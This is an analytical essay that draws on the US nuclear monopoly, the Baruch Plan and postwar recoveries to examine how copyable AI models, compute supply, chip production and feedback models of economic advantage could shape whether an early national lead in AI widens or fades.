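American planners did not think the bomb alone would win a war against the Soviet Union. In May 1949 a military committee concluded that even atomic strikes on seventy cities would not defeat the Soviet Union, according to Holloway's *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*. The war plan that followed assumed that Soviet armies would still overrun Western Europe. The Western allies would hold Britain and North Africa, bomb from there, and eventually fight their way back onto the continent, much as they had in 1944. Soviet planners seem to have expected roughly the same war. The United States had a monopoly on the most powerful weapon in existence but did not have a decisive strategic advantage as Bostrom defines it.

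The monopoly still had political effects. Holloway thinks it gave American leaders the confidence to commit to defending Western Europe, which they did in the North Atlantic Treaty of April 1949. During the Berlin crisis of 1948, President Harry Truman sent B-29 bombers to Europe as a signal, although the ones he sent could not carry atomic bombs. The bomb made the Soviet leader, Joseph Stalin, more cautious about war but less willing to compromise, because he feared that any concession would look like weakness and invite more pressure. The Americans had hoped the Soviet delegation would be more pliable at the foreign ministers' meeting in London in September 1945, but found it stubborn.

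### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States tried to turn its atomic monopoly into a permanent rule. Its representative, the financier Bernard Baruch, presented a plan to the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission. His speech, published by the Atomic Archive as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every activity that could lead to a bomb, starting with the world's uranium and thorium. It alone could research atomic explosives, and it would license and inspect all other atomic activity. Baruch wanted it to lead the world in atomic knowledge because otherwise it might not recognise misuse. The Authority would have been close to a singleton in this one field.

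Two conditions caused most of the trouble. Under the first, states that broke the rules would face swift punishment, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect an offender. Delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic", according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*. Under the second, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the system of control was working.

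Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, made a counter-proposal. The American ambassador in Moscow, Smith (1946), summarised it in a telegram as an agreement to ban the production and use of atomic weapons and to destroy existing stocks. The two plans had the same final aim but differed in who had to act first and so risk being cheated. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and give up its bomb project while the United States still had bombs. Gromyko's would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check what was happening in Soviet laboratories.

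On 30 December the commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the Soviet Union could veto them in the Security Council, so the plan went no further. The Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes it as a dead letter by early 1947. With its conventional forces shrinking fast and Soviet troops still in eastern Europe, the United States would not give up its bombs without the controls it had asked for.

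Better terms might not have saved the Baruch Plan. In November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with inspection bodies, but the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Soviet cables from those months, cautions that this does not mean he thought an agreement possible or desirable. A scientific adviser had warned Moscow that opposing the whole idea of verification looked weak, and Stalin wanted to deny the United States any political gain from its atomic monopoly. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. Such a late recollection is weak evidence by itself, but it fits Stalin's decision to order a crash programme on 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima.

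The United States could not make the Soviet Union accept the Baruch Plan short of war. It could offer to give up its bombs at the end of the process, but a government that expected to have its own within a few years had little reason to accept inspections and lose its veto in return. An AI leader that asked its rivals to submit to a similar authority would have to offer them something they valued more than catching up, or be ready to stop them by force.

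### Why the United States did not attack

A state that expects to lose its lead has a reason to use it while it can. *Historical Trends on Preemption* attributes to the philosopher Bertrand Russell and to Winston Churchill the argument that if the democracies should have fought Hitler before he was ready, they should also have fought Stalin while only the United States had the bomb. But Russell's public position in the first years after the war was that the West should threaten war unless the Soviet Union accepted international control, and he thought it would probably give in.

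According to the historian Gentile, the idea of preventive war became widespread in the American armed forces, but its supporters were often cryptic about it because striking first went against a powerful national ideal. Time's *Background For War* still made the argument in 1950, after the Soviet test. It said that the United States would keep building more bombs than the Soviet Union, but that its lead would matter less every year because a couple of hundred Soviet bombs would be enough to destroy the centres of American industry.

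*Historical Trends on Preemption* gives moral aversion to starting a war as the most important reason the United States did not act on this logic. It also cites the diplomat George Kennan's judgment that Stalin was much less of a gambler than Hitler. Military weakness probably deserves as much weight as moral aversion. The official stockpile in 1947 was 13 bombs, and in 1949 government planners doubted that ruining seventy cities would bring victory. NSC 68, the policy review that Truman requested after the Soviet test, argued against a preventive war both because many Americans would find it repugnant and because atomic strikes alone would probably not make the Soviet government surrender. Since both reasons applied at once, nobody can tell from this case whether moral aversion would restrain a government that expected to win quickly and easily.

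American leaders also thought they had more time. Holloway notes that the Soviet test came several years earlier than the Central Intelligence Agency had considered probable. A government that overestimates how long its lead will last may wait too long to use it.

### How the monopoly ended, and the rule that came later

Spies shortened the American nuclear monopoly. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked on the American project at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the Nagasaki bomb, and the first Soviet device was a close copy. Theodore Hall, a young physicist, and David Greenglass, a machinist, also passed on information from Los Alamos. Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union one or two years. If so, with perfect security the monopoly would have lasted five or six years instead of four.

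Copying the stolen design was quicker than inventing one, but production still took years because the Soviet Union had to build uranium mines, reactors and chemical plants in a country devastated by war. Its first test came twenty months after the date its government had set in 1946. According to Holloway, it did not have enough plutonium for a second bomb until 1 November 1949, or for a third until the end of December.

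The next American lead was even shorter. The United States tested a true hydrogen bomb in November 1952, and the Soviet Union did so three years later, after testing an intermediate type in 1953. Norris (2013) argues in *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* that the Soviet Union matched every technical advantage the United States pursued, from smaller warheads to more accurate missiles, before the United States could get any lasting benefit from it.

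A durable rule about who may have nuclear weapons came only in 1968, nineteen years after the American monopoly ended. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which American and Soviet diplomats drafted together, the five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 could keep their weapons, and the other members promised not to acquire any. In return, the five promised to share peaceful nuclear technology and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Italian diplomats complained that the treaty was unequal, and India refused to sign.

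The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three built nuclear weapons. North Korea withdrew in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. These are large gaps, but about 190 states belong, and most have kept their promise not to build the bomb.

The American stockpile peaked in 1967 at 31,255 warheads by Norris's figures, several times the Soviet number. The United States still needed Soviet agreement to write the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which diplomats finished the next year, and it had to give the Soviet Union a privileged place in return. The treaty also protected the nuclear status of China, which had first tested a bomb in 1964 and did not join until 1992. This unequal rule has lasted for more than half a century, but it fixed the advantage of five countries.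 The United States had earlier failed to fix a rule by itself, when it had a nuclear monopoly.

### Defeated powers recover

A victor may face its defeated rivals again within a generation. To measure how the two world wars affected national output, Organski and Kugler projected countries' prewar growth forward and compared the projections with actual output. Winners and neutral countries departed little from their projected paths over the long run. Losers' output fell much further at first, but then grew unusually fast and returned to its projected path in about 15 to 20 years. Organski and Kugler called this recovery the Phoenix factor.

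A country whose output falls to half of its prewar trend has to grow about 3.5 percentage points a year faster than that trend to catch up in twenty years. If the trend was 3%, the country has to grow about 6.5% a year for two decades.

Kugler and Arbetman (1989), in *Exploring the “Phoenix Factor” with the Collective Goods Perspective*, tested the economist Mancur Olson's possible explanation for rapid growth after defeat. Olson argued that defeat destroys the interest groups that protect their members from competition, which lets the economy grow faster. American aid does not seem to explain West Germany's growth, because Britain and France each received more Marshall aid and grew more slowly.

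Two wars are a small sample, particularly since Germany lost both, and the countries with good output figures were mostly industrial. *Demographic and Economic Consequences of Conflict* examines the most severe international and civil wars after 1920 and finds that economic recovery depended on a country's level of development. All the belligerents made up their population losses, and the most developed recovered economically within one generation. Less developed countries regained only part of their earlier performance, and the least developed fell into lasting poverty. The rivals most likely to matter in a contest over AI are in the most developed group.

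Defeated powers that recovered did not always challenge the victors' settlement. Germany overthrew the settlement after recovering from the First World War, but by the 1960s West Germany and Japan were rich again and among the strongest supporters of the American-led order. The victors had occupied both countries after 1945 and replaced their governments, and both feared the Soviet Union, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of generous terms. It does show that a victor can preserve its rules without keeping its former enemies poor.

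### Consent or exclusion

The political scientist Kyle Lascurettes disputes Ikenberry's emphasis on consent. In *Orders of Exclusion* (2020), which covers more than three hundred years of order-building, he argues that dominant states seek to change the basic rules when they see a major new threat, whether from a powerful state or a hostile ideology. They write the new rules to stop that threat from gaining influence. On this view, a victor may make concessions to some states, but does so to unite them against another.

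The four settlements support both Ikenberry and Lascurettes. The victors of 1815 readmitted France within three years, as Ikenberry would expect. But Austria, Prussia and Russia then used their meetings to oppose constitutional revolutions, and in 1821 an Austrian army crushed the one in Naples with Prussian and Russian approval. The United States after 1991 fits Lascurettes better. It had no serious rival and could have demanded a great deal, but it left most of the basic rules alone, perhaps because nothing frightened it enough to change them.

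Versailles shows the danger of exclusion. The victors left Germany and Soviet Russia out of the peace negotiations and at first out of the League, and in 1939 the two agreed to divide Poland between them. Lascurettes may be right that victors write rules to exclude rivals, but Ikenberry may also be right that rules last longer when other states have reason to accept them. A state that the rules shut out has a reason to overturn them once it is strong enough. The Phoenix factor suggests that an industrial country could regain that strength in about twenty years.

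### What so few cases can show

Four settlements are too few to estimate a success rate, and two of them are still partly in force. If victors generally had an even chance of keeping their main security rules for a century, the settlements of 1815 and 1919 would still both fail a quarter of the time. The number of failures also depends on when the Vienna order ended, which historians place anywhere from the 1820s to 1914. The settlements also influenced one another. The British Foreign Office commissioned a history of the Congress of Vienna to prepare for the negotiations of 1919, and the planners of 1945 tried to avoid the mistakes of Versailles.

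A single case can still disprove a general claim. The Baruch Plan failed even though the United States alone had the atomic bomb, so sole possession of a decisive technology doesn't guarantee the power to write the rules for it. Britain and France have kept their vetoes as their power has declined, which shows that rules can outlast the strength of the states they favour. These cases don't show how often an AI victor would succeed, and some of the conditions that limited earlier victors might not apply to it.

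One condition is that countries' growth rates differed by only a few percentage points. A leader whose power grows 3 points a year faster than its rival's increases its relative lead by about 13% in four years, the length of the US nuclear monopoly. If the difference were 100 points, the lead would roughly double every year, reaching about 16 times its original size in four years. No country has sustained such a gap, but an intelligence explosion might make it possible in the capabilities that matter.

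The populations of defeated countries also mostly survived. Germany and Japan recovered because they still had engineers, managers and officials who knew how to run an industrial economy, and the victors wanted their work and cooperation. A victor whose AI systems did most of the work would need defeated people less. It could deny them the chips and power plants required to rebuild, or use far more violence than the victors of 1945 did after Germany and Japan surrendered.

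Earlier leaders also died, and their successors could drop the rules they inherited. Lord Castlereagh, the British foreign secretary who did much to create the Concert of Europe, died in 1822, and his successor had little interest in its meetings. Franklin Roosevelt died before delegates signed the UN Charter. The death of a victor's opponent could matter just as much. Holloway considers Stalin's death in March 1953, rather than American hints about using nuclear weapons, the key event in ending the Korean War. AI systems that kept carrying out the original leader's policy would give successors fewer chances to drop it.

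## How copyable AI systems change the sources of national power

In Organski's formula, power is population times productivity times political capacity, and population is usually the slowest of the three to change. A government that wants a larger workforce has to wait about twenty years for children to grow up, or persuade foreigners to immigrate. The owner of a trained AI model can double a workforce much faster, because the model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the file can run as many copies as their chips can hold.

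CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues in *National Power After AI* that major innovations change the value of a country's existing assets, as railways did for countries rich in the ingredients of steel. Strategists therefore make a mistake if they consider only how AI could make a country's aircraft and businesses 10% better. CSET expects China's population and total economy to stay larger than America's for the foreseeable future. But if machines gradually take over mental work, a large population will matter less and the resources AI runs on will matter more.

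### AI workers in the formula

The simplest way to bring AI into the formula is to add AI workers to the people:

power = (people + AI workers) × productivity × political capacity

An AI worker here means enough AI labour to do one average person's work, however many copies of a model that takes. In the earlier example of two invented countries, the poorer one had 80% of the richer one's power. If the richer country adds 50 million AI workers to its 100 million people, its power rises from 6 trillion to 9 trillion, and the poorer country then has 53% as much. The same increase would take 41 years through human population growth of 1% a year.

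The gain is smaller if the new workers share the existing equipment. Economists often assume that 1% more workers with the same buildings and machines produce about 0.6% more. On that assumption, 50% more workers raise output by only 28%, and the poorer country keeps 63% of the richer one's power.

AI also enters the formula through productivity, when people use it as a tool. If an accountant finishes twice as many audits with the help of AI, an analyst can count the gain as higher productivity or as an additional AI worker, but counting it as both would exaggerate the country's power. The distinction matters because a tool's benefits are limited by the number of people available to use it, while AI workers that need little supervision remove that limit.

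AI could raise or lower a government's political capacity. Better software might help it find tax evaders, and CSET thinks AI that needs a lot of data may favour authoritarian states, which already monitor their populations closely. But many governments raise much of their revenue by taxing wages, which AI workers don't earn. If the richer country's government could collect only 70% of the revenue expected for its new economy, the country's power would be 6.3 trillion instead of 9 trillion, hardly more than before it had any AI. The country's companies may also own most of the AI workers, and its power would then depend on whether the government can tax or direct those companies.

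### From chips to workers

The number of copies that can run at once follows from a division:

copies = available compute ÷ compute per copy

Analysts often measure compute in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 H100-equivalents and each copy of an AI system needs two. The centre can run 50,000 copies. If the owner doubles the number of chips or halves the compute each copy needs, the centre can run 100,000 copies as soon as the change takes effect. With both changes, it can run 200,000. The new copies start with the same skills as the old ones.

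Anthropic said in September that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. These agents are copies of a model that carry out tasks by themselves. Running around the clock, 30,000 of them work as many hours as 126,000 people on a forty-hour week.

However, hours are a poor measure of work. Anthropic rated its model Claude as leading 26% of the company's AI research and development, meaning Claude could finish most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Anthropic found no measured area in which Claude worked without people. In November, *Our latest work* from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, listed a test of six models on real tasks from the institute. None met the institute's standard for an employee, including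 the two models that led its general index. Nobody can yet say how many AI workers, as the formula defines them, Anthropic's 30,000 agents amount to.

However many copies of an AI system can run at first, that number can grow very quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to run a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, while the compute available for running models grows about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends would allow 25 times as many copies each year. The number of human researchers grows by at most 4% a year, so a 25-fold increase would take at least 82 years.

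The 2.5-fold figure has held up. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of newly sold AI chips had grown at that rate since 2024, doubling about every nine months. The tenfold figure is much less certain. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance falls 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. The tenfold figure also applies only to abilities a model already has. Companies usually want their newest and best model, which may need more compute per copy than the last one, so the number of copies at the frontier grows more slowly.

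For some kinds of work, more copies also cannot replace a better model. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's strongest player, beat tens of thousands of people who voted on each move with advice from four world-class players. Unlike people in a crowd, copies of a single model also tend to make the same mistakes.

The work that people must still do also limits how much extra AI copies can help. The Decoder reported that human review of code has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. If people must do a tenth of a job and AI does the rest instantly, the whole job gets done ten times faster, and adding more copies will not speed it up further. Some things cannot be sped up at all. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* quotes the company's examples, such as learning what a drug does over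 decades of use, or holding an election before the constitution allows.

### How a rival gets copies

A country can copy another country's AI model, but not its population. If a country that is behind in AI obtains the leader's model, each copy it runs is as capable as each of the leader's. The three main ways to obtain the model, or something close to it, are theft, distillation and open release.

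A thief needs only a model's weights to copy it. A trillion weights, stored at one byte each, take up a terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. The owner still has the original and may not notice the theft. The Soviet Union needed years to build an atomic bomb from the description Klaus Fuchs passed on, but a government that stole a model and already had suitable chips could be running it within days.

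A country that stole a model could still run only as many copies as its chips allowed. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, has a data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia with the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. If each copy of the stolen model needed the computing power of two H100s, Horinger could run about 40,000 copies and Colossus 2 about 580,000. The country's engineers would probably have to adapt the model to different chips first, and Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented.

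Stolen weights also go out of date, because they do not contain the methods for training the next model. Companies guard those methods. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, concluded from Anthropic's internal data that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic removed a lot from the published report because revealing what drove the speed-up could give others "a roadmap", co-founder Sam McCandlish said, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). A spy could steal the methods too, but would have to keep stealing them as they changed.

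Distillation means training a model on another model's outputs. The follower sends the leader's model many questions or tasks, collects the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. This gets the follower many of the leader's results without repeating the research behind them. But the follower needs a reasonably good model to start with, compute for the training, and access to the leader's model. It also gains little in areas its questions don't cover. The leader can make distillation harder by closing suspicious accounts or hiding the steps its model took to reach an answer, and outsiders cannot distill a model that the leader keeps for internal use.

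Pathways AI's blog essay *Glimpses of AI Progress* (2025) predicts that distillation and falling costs will eventually spread AI widely, and that by 2030 AGI will not be very expensive to make. It also predicts that demand for compute will exceed the world's supply for several years, because agents cost a lot to run. If these guesses are right, many countries will have very capable models, but only a few will have large AI workforces.

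With open release, a developer publishes the weights and anyone can download them. The follower doesn't have to steal the model and can change it as it likes. It can also remove the safeguards, since nobody controls access. The British government's AI Security Institute warned of this in findings covered by The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. But the follower lacks the newest model if the leader keeps that one closed, and it has no assurance that the publisher will release the next one.

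In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) compare a country that relies on foreign AI to one that flies foreign aircraft, which depends on its supplier no matter how many it buys. The comparison fits AI that a country rents over the internet better than it fits downloaded weights, because a supplier can withhold spare parts for a jet but can't take back a file the country already has.

The best open models now come largely from Chinese companies such as Z.ai. Open release helps China catch up and also gives other countries an alternative to American companies. Amodei's plan for a coalition of democracies depends on offering those countries a share in the benefits of AI, but a government that can download a nearly equal model for free has less reason to accept the coalition's conditions.

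### What a gap of four months means

Researchers usually measure how far followers trail by how long ago the best closed models were as good as today's best open ones. This is a rough guide to the gap between the United States and China because most leading closed models are American, though some Chinese models are closed and some American ones are open. In May 2026, Epoch AI calculated that open models had trailed by an average of four months since January on its general capabilities index, compared with three months in an earlier measurement. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only hacking and cyberdefence skills. It found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as a closed model from February on narrow tasks, and about as well as one from November 2025 on longer simulated attacks.

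| Source | What it measured | Published | Open models' lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General capabilities | October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General capabilities | May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Cyber tasks | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber tasks | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

These figures don't show whether the gap is growing. It widened slightly on Epoch AI's general measure, while AISI's range was narrower than the 6 to 10 months it had found for earlier models. The October figure for cyber tasks comes from different tests and a newer Chinese model, GLM-5.3, so it doesn't show that the gap has widened since July.

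A lag in months also doesn't show how much the leader improved in that time. If ability, on some scale, doubles every year, a leader four months ahead is 26% more able than the follower. If it doubles every four months, the same leader is twice as able. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) points to this problem with a different index. GLM-5.2 scored 51, level with a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model at the time scored 60. CAISI, the American government's counterpart to AISI, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" on cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. That is consistent with AISI's result, although it sounds much worse than a lag of four to seven months.

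The larger omission is the number of copies. Suppose a follower is four months behind, so the leader's model does 26% more work per copy, and the leader has 25 times as much compute. If copies of both models need the same compute, the leader's AI workforce does more than 30 times as much work. Most of that advantage comes from the chips, since with equal models the leader would still do 25 times as much. A follower with three times the leader's compute could get 50% more done even if its model were a full year behind and did half as much work per copy, at least in work where more copies can make up for lower quality.

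Judging national power by a ranking of models is therefore like comparing two countries' best engineers without counting how many engineers each has. How much of the AI systems' work reaches the wider economy depends separately on adoption.

### What cannot be copied

Since models spread so easily, many analysts look for the basis of a lasting lead in compute. A country that takes a chip from a rival deprives the rival of it, and making another requires some of the most complicated factories in the world. Clancy and Naugle even measure a country's power in AI mainly by its total compute, alongside the number of frontier models it has. Hanso (2025) quotes the RAND researcher Lennart Heim, who expects a compute advantage to compound "into a broader economic advantage over time".

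Huawei's production shows how large the advantage is. Epoch AI estimates that the company will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, about a quarter of Nvidia's 5.9 million, and that each Huawei chip has roughly a seventh of the computing power of an Nvidia chip on paper. Huawei's total output would be about 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. These figures compare two companies rather than two countries, since Nvidia sells worldwide and Chinese developers also use foreign chips that they bought, smuggled or rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also warns that H100-equivalents measure only peak calculating speed. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's newest chip may match Nvidia's in memory bandwidth per dollar.

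Huawei's main obstacle is memory. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory to supply data fast enough, and Chinese companies are only beginning to make it in quantity. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. Over the same period, however, Nvidia's advantage in computing per gigabyte should grow from nearly threefold to ninefold, so its overall advantage would fall only from about 200-fold to 100-fold. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese-made memory alone, its output could stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

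Smuggling helps China get AI hardware, but not enough for it to catch up. *Data Insights* includes an analysis of trade records in which China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia reported only $0.6 billion of exports. The difference is consistent with about $3 billion in smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as Chinese factories could supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

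Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports an opposing view from one Huawei executive, who claims that Chinese chip companies have largely overcome the American restrictions. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* confirms that Chinese chips now run popular models and have begun to train some. This shows that the chips work, which Epoch AI does not dispute, but Huawei is still limited by how many it can make and how much computing each can do.

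Part of the difficulty is tacit skill, which people learn by doing a job and cannot fully write down. Chip factories depend on it to keep defects low. Defects ruin a larger share of large chips than of small ones. At a hypothetical rate of 0.2 defects per square centimetre, about 26% of chips measuring 665 square millimetres would be free of defects, compared with 45% of those measuring 400. Huawei shrank the two processors in its main AI chip from about 665 square millimetres each to about 400 when it moved more production from Taiwan's TSMC to a Chinese manufacturer. Epoch AI thinks the likely reason was defects, which a stolen blueprint would not have prevented.

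Organisations are hard to copy as well. At Anthropic, an automatic monitor checks every action by the company's agents before it takes effect. According to Mint, the monitor checked more than a billion decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000, and staff review about 50 of the most serious cases each week. A rival that stole Claude would have to build its own supervision system or run tens of thousands of agents in its laboratories without one.

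Compute is a less secure basis for a lead than the production figures suggest, because no single country controls its supply. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but TSMC makes the most advanced ones in Taiwan, with Dutch machines and mostly South Korean memory. An American lead in compute therefore depends on allies, any of whom could weaken it. The United States could also weaken its own lead by exporting chips. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. The council is more pessimistic than Epoch AI about Huawei, claiming that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's output. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate, by which a hundred times Huawei's 2026 output would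 be nearly four times Nvidia's.

China's advantages are in electricity and manufacturing. It generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, so it can run less efficient chips. Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, while Anthropic and Amazon's data centre at New Carlisle, Indiana, needs about 1.6 by Epoch AI's figures. At Horinger's rate, China could power all the chips Huawei makes in 2026 with less than two gigawatts, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors. Nvidia's output would need about 36 gigawatts at New Carlisle's rate, although its newest chips need less for the same work. Electricity is therefore a much more pressing problem for the leader. Clancy and Naugle point out that a country strong in chips can grow for a time and then run short of power or water. China's surplus electricity is of little use while it lacks chips, but would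 become a large advantage if it could make or buy many of them.

Manufacturing matters because AI workers can design a drone but cannot build one without a factory. China produces more than a quarter of the world's manufactured goods and installs over half of its new industrial robots each year. Suppose the leader has ten times as many workers as the follower, counting both people and AIs, but half as many factories. Under the earlier assumption, extended so that 1% more factories raise output by 0.4%, the leader produces about three times as much as the follower. For goods that each need a fixed amount of factory time, such as artillery shells, it produces half as much, however many AI workers it has.

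China's electricity supply and factories give it time to work on chips. Epoch AI does not expect China to have its own advanced chipmaking machines until after 2030. Huawei plans to introduce its first AI chip with stacked layers of processors in 2030, which would partly make up for the lack of those machines, but Nvidia should have a more advanced version in 2028. A lead in compute can therefore last through many generations of models, even though rivals may match each generation within months, but these estimates do not imply that the lead would be permanent.

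## Whether an early AI lead widens or fades

The formula for the time to parity takes the growth rates of the leader and the follower as given, but a lead in AI could itself change them. The leader grows faster if its AI helps it build still better AI or earns money to buy more chips, but the follower also grows faster if it can copy what the leader has already worked out. Both effects would act at once, and the first link of the chain depends on which is stronger.

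Sytsma's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, models mathematically how the two forces combine. Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a regime in which economic feedback keeps widening a lead until the follower can no longer restore the balance in time to matter. This is weaker than Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage because it describes a growing income gap, not an ability to defeat anyone. Sytsma adds that such a regime need not be permanent.

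### The equations

The model contains two economies and tracks the gaps between them. Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio, so 0 means parity, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much. The income gap is

Δy = α × Δκ + (1 − α) × (Δx + Δz)

Here Δy is the gap in income per person, Δκ the gap in capital per person (such as buildings and machines), Δx the gap in the quality of technology, and Δz the gap in deployment, or the effective labour each economy gets from using AI. The constant α is capital's share of income, which Sytsma sets at 0.3. Suppose the leader's technology is twice as good and its use of AI gives it three times as much effective labour per person. With equal capital, its income per person is 3.5 times the follower's. Investors then build more factories in the leader's economy, where returns are higher, and once capital has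 fully adjusted, the leader's income per person is six times the follower's.

Three more equations give the yearly change in the gaps in technology, deployment and hardware (Δh):

change in Δx = φ + λx × Δx + β × (the smaller of Δz and Δh)

change in Δz = ξ + ρ × Δx + λz × Δz − τ × (Δz − Δh, if positive)

change in Δh = ψ + μ × Δy + λh × Δh

| Symbol | What it measures | Range Sytsma used |
|---|---|---|
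| φ, ξ, ψ | The leader's temporary head start in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 |
| λx | Effect of the technology gap on its own growth | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| β | Effect of deployment on technology, through learning from use | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | Effect of better technology on deployment | 0 to 1 |
| λz | Effect of the deployment gap on its own growth | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |
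| μ | Effect of the income gap on hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| λh | Effect of the hardware gap on its own growth | −0.37 to −0.10 |

The head start lasts between three months and two years and then fades. After that, the other terms determine the outcome. A negative λ means the gap shrinks by itself, as rivals imitate the leader or build their own data centres. If λ is −0.14, the gap halves every five years.

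The sign of λx greatly affects the size of the lead. If the leader's technology starts out 65% better than the follower's and no other forces act, after ten years it is only 13% better when λx is −0.14, but more than 400 times as good when λx is 0.25. The second figure is so large because the gaps are logarithms. When the logarithm of a ratio grows by a steady percentage, the ratio itself grows by a larger percentage each year.

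### Three ways for a lead to widen

Sytsma calls the system stable if the gaps shrink back towards zero once the head start is over. When hardware is plentiful and investment responds quickly, stability requires two things:

λx + λz < 0

λx × λz > β × ρ

An early lead disappears if two conditions hold. The first is that the gaps in technology and deployment, taken together, tend to fade. The second is that the product of their fade rates is greater than the product of β and ρ, which measure how strongly each gap widens the other. If both gaps fade at 0.2 a year, the product of their fade rates is 0.04. When β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the lead disappears. When they are both 0.9, their product is 0.81 and the lead widens, even though either gap alone would have halved every three and a half years.

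An intelligence explosion is the simplest way to break these conditions. In the model, it means that λx is positive, so better AI itself speeds up further improvement. Since λz is always negative, λx × λz is then also negative and cannot exceed β × ρ, so the lead widens whatever the other values are.

A deployment flywheel can widen the lead even if technology leaks to the follower. The leader uses its AI more widely, learns from that use, improves the AI and then finds more uses for it. For example, an AI system that reads ten million hospital scans a year gives its developer more mistakes to learn from than one that reads ten thousand. The flywheel is the case above in which β and ρ are both 0.9.

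Hardware reinvestment works through money. The leader spends its extra income on chips and data centres, runs more AI on them, learns from that and earns more. When hardware is scarce and investment responds quickly, the lead widens if

β × μ > λx × (λh + μ)

With β at 0.9, μ at 0.1 and both λx and λh at −0.2, the left side is 0.09 and the right side is 0.02, so the lead widens. If the leader puts much less into hardware and μ is only 0.01, the left side falls to 0.009, the right side rises to 0.038 and the lead fades. A chip shortage therefore slows the leader but can also protect its lead, provided the leader can afford new chips faster than the follower can.

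When hardware is plentiful, slow investment delays the income gains from better technology, but the technology gap between the leader and the follower keeps growing in the meantime.

### What the simulations found

Nobody has measured most of these parameters, so Sytsma drew them at random from the ranges in the table and ran the model 4,000 times, simulating 20 years each time. In about 21% of the runs, the economies converged. In about 28%, the income gap was widening but had not reached a hundredfold difference by year 20. In the remaining 51%, the gap had reached a hundredfold by then.

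Starting from parity, a leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower to reach a hundred times the follower's income in 20 years. If it then spent a tenth of its income on AI hardware, that spending would be ten times the follower's entire income.

A longer head start made the gap more extreme but hardly changed how often it widened. The share of runs that reached a hundredfold gap rose from 39% with a three-month head start and slow investment to 62% with a two-year head start and fast investment. The share that converged stayed between 20% and 24% throughout.

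Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96%) had a positive λx. Hardware reinvestment accounted for 80. The deployment flywheel accounted for only 2, because a leader that deploys AI quickly soon runs short of chips, and hardware then becomes the main force. Sytsma's summary for general readers, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median time of about 10 years with an intelligence explosion, though some cases took as little as three, and about 14.5 years without one.

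He also tested what a follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. In "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to chips and supply chains, which slows the leader's research and hardware growth. In "ecosystem containment", the follower persuades other countries not to adopt the leader's AI. This table shows how often each policy prevented a hundredfold gap by year 20, in runs that would otherwise have reached one.

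| Policy and strength | Intelligence explosion present | No intelligence explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Denial, weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Denial, medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
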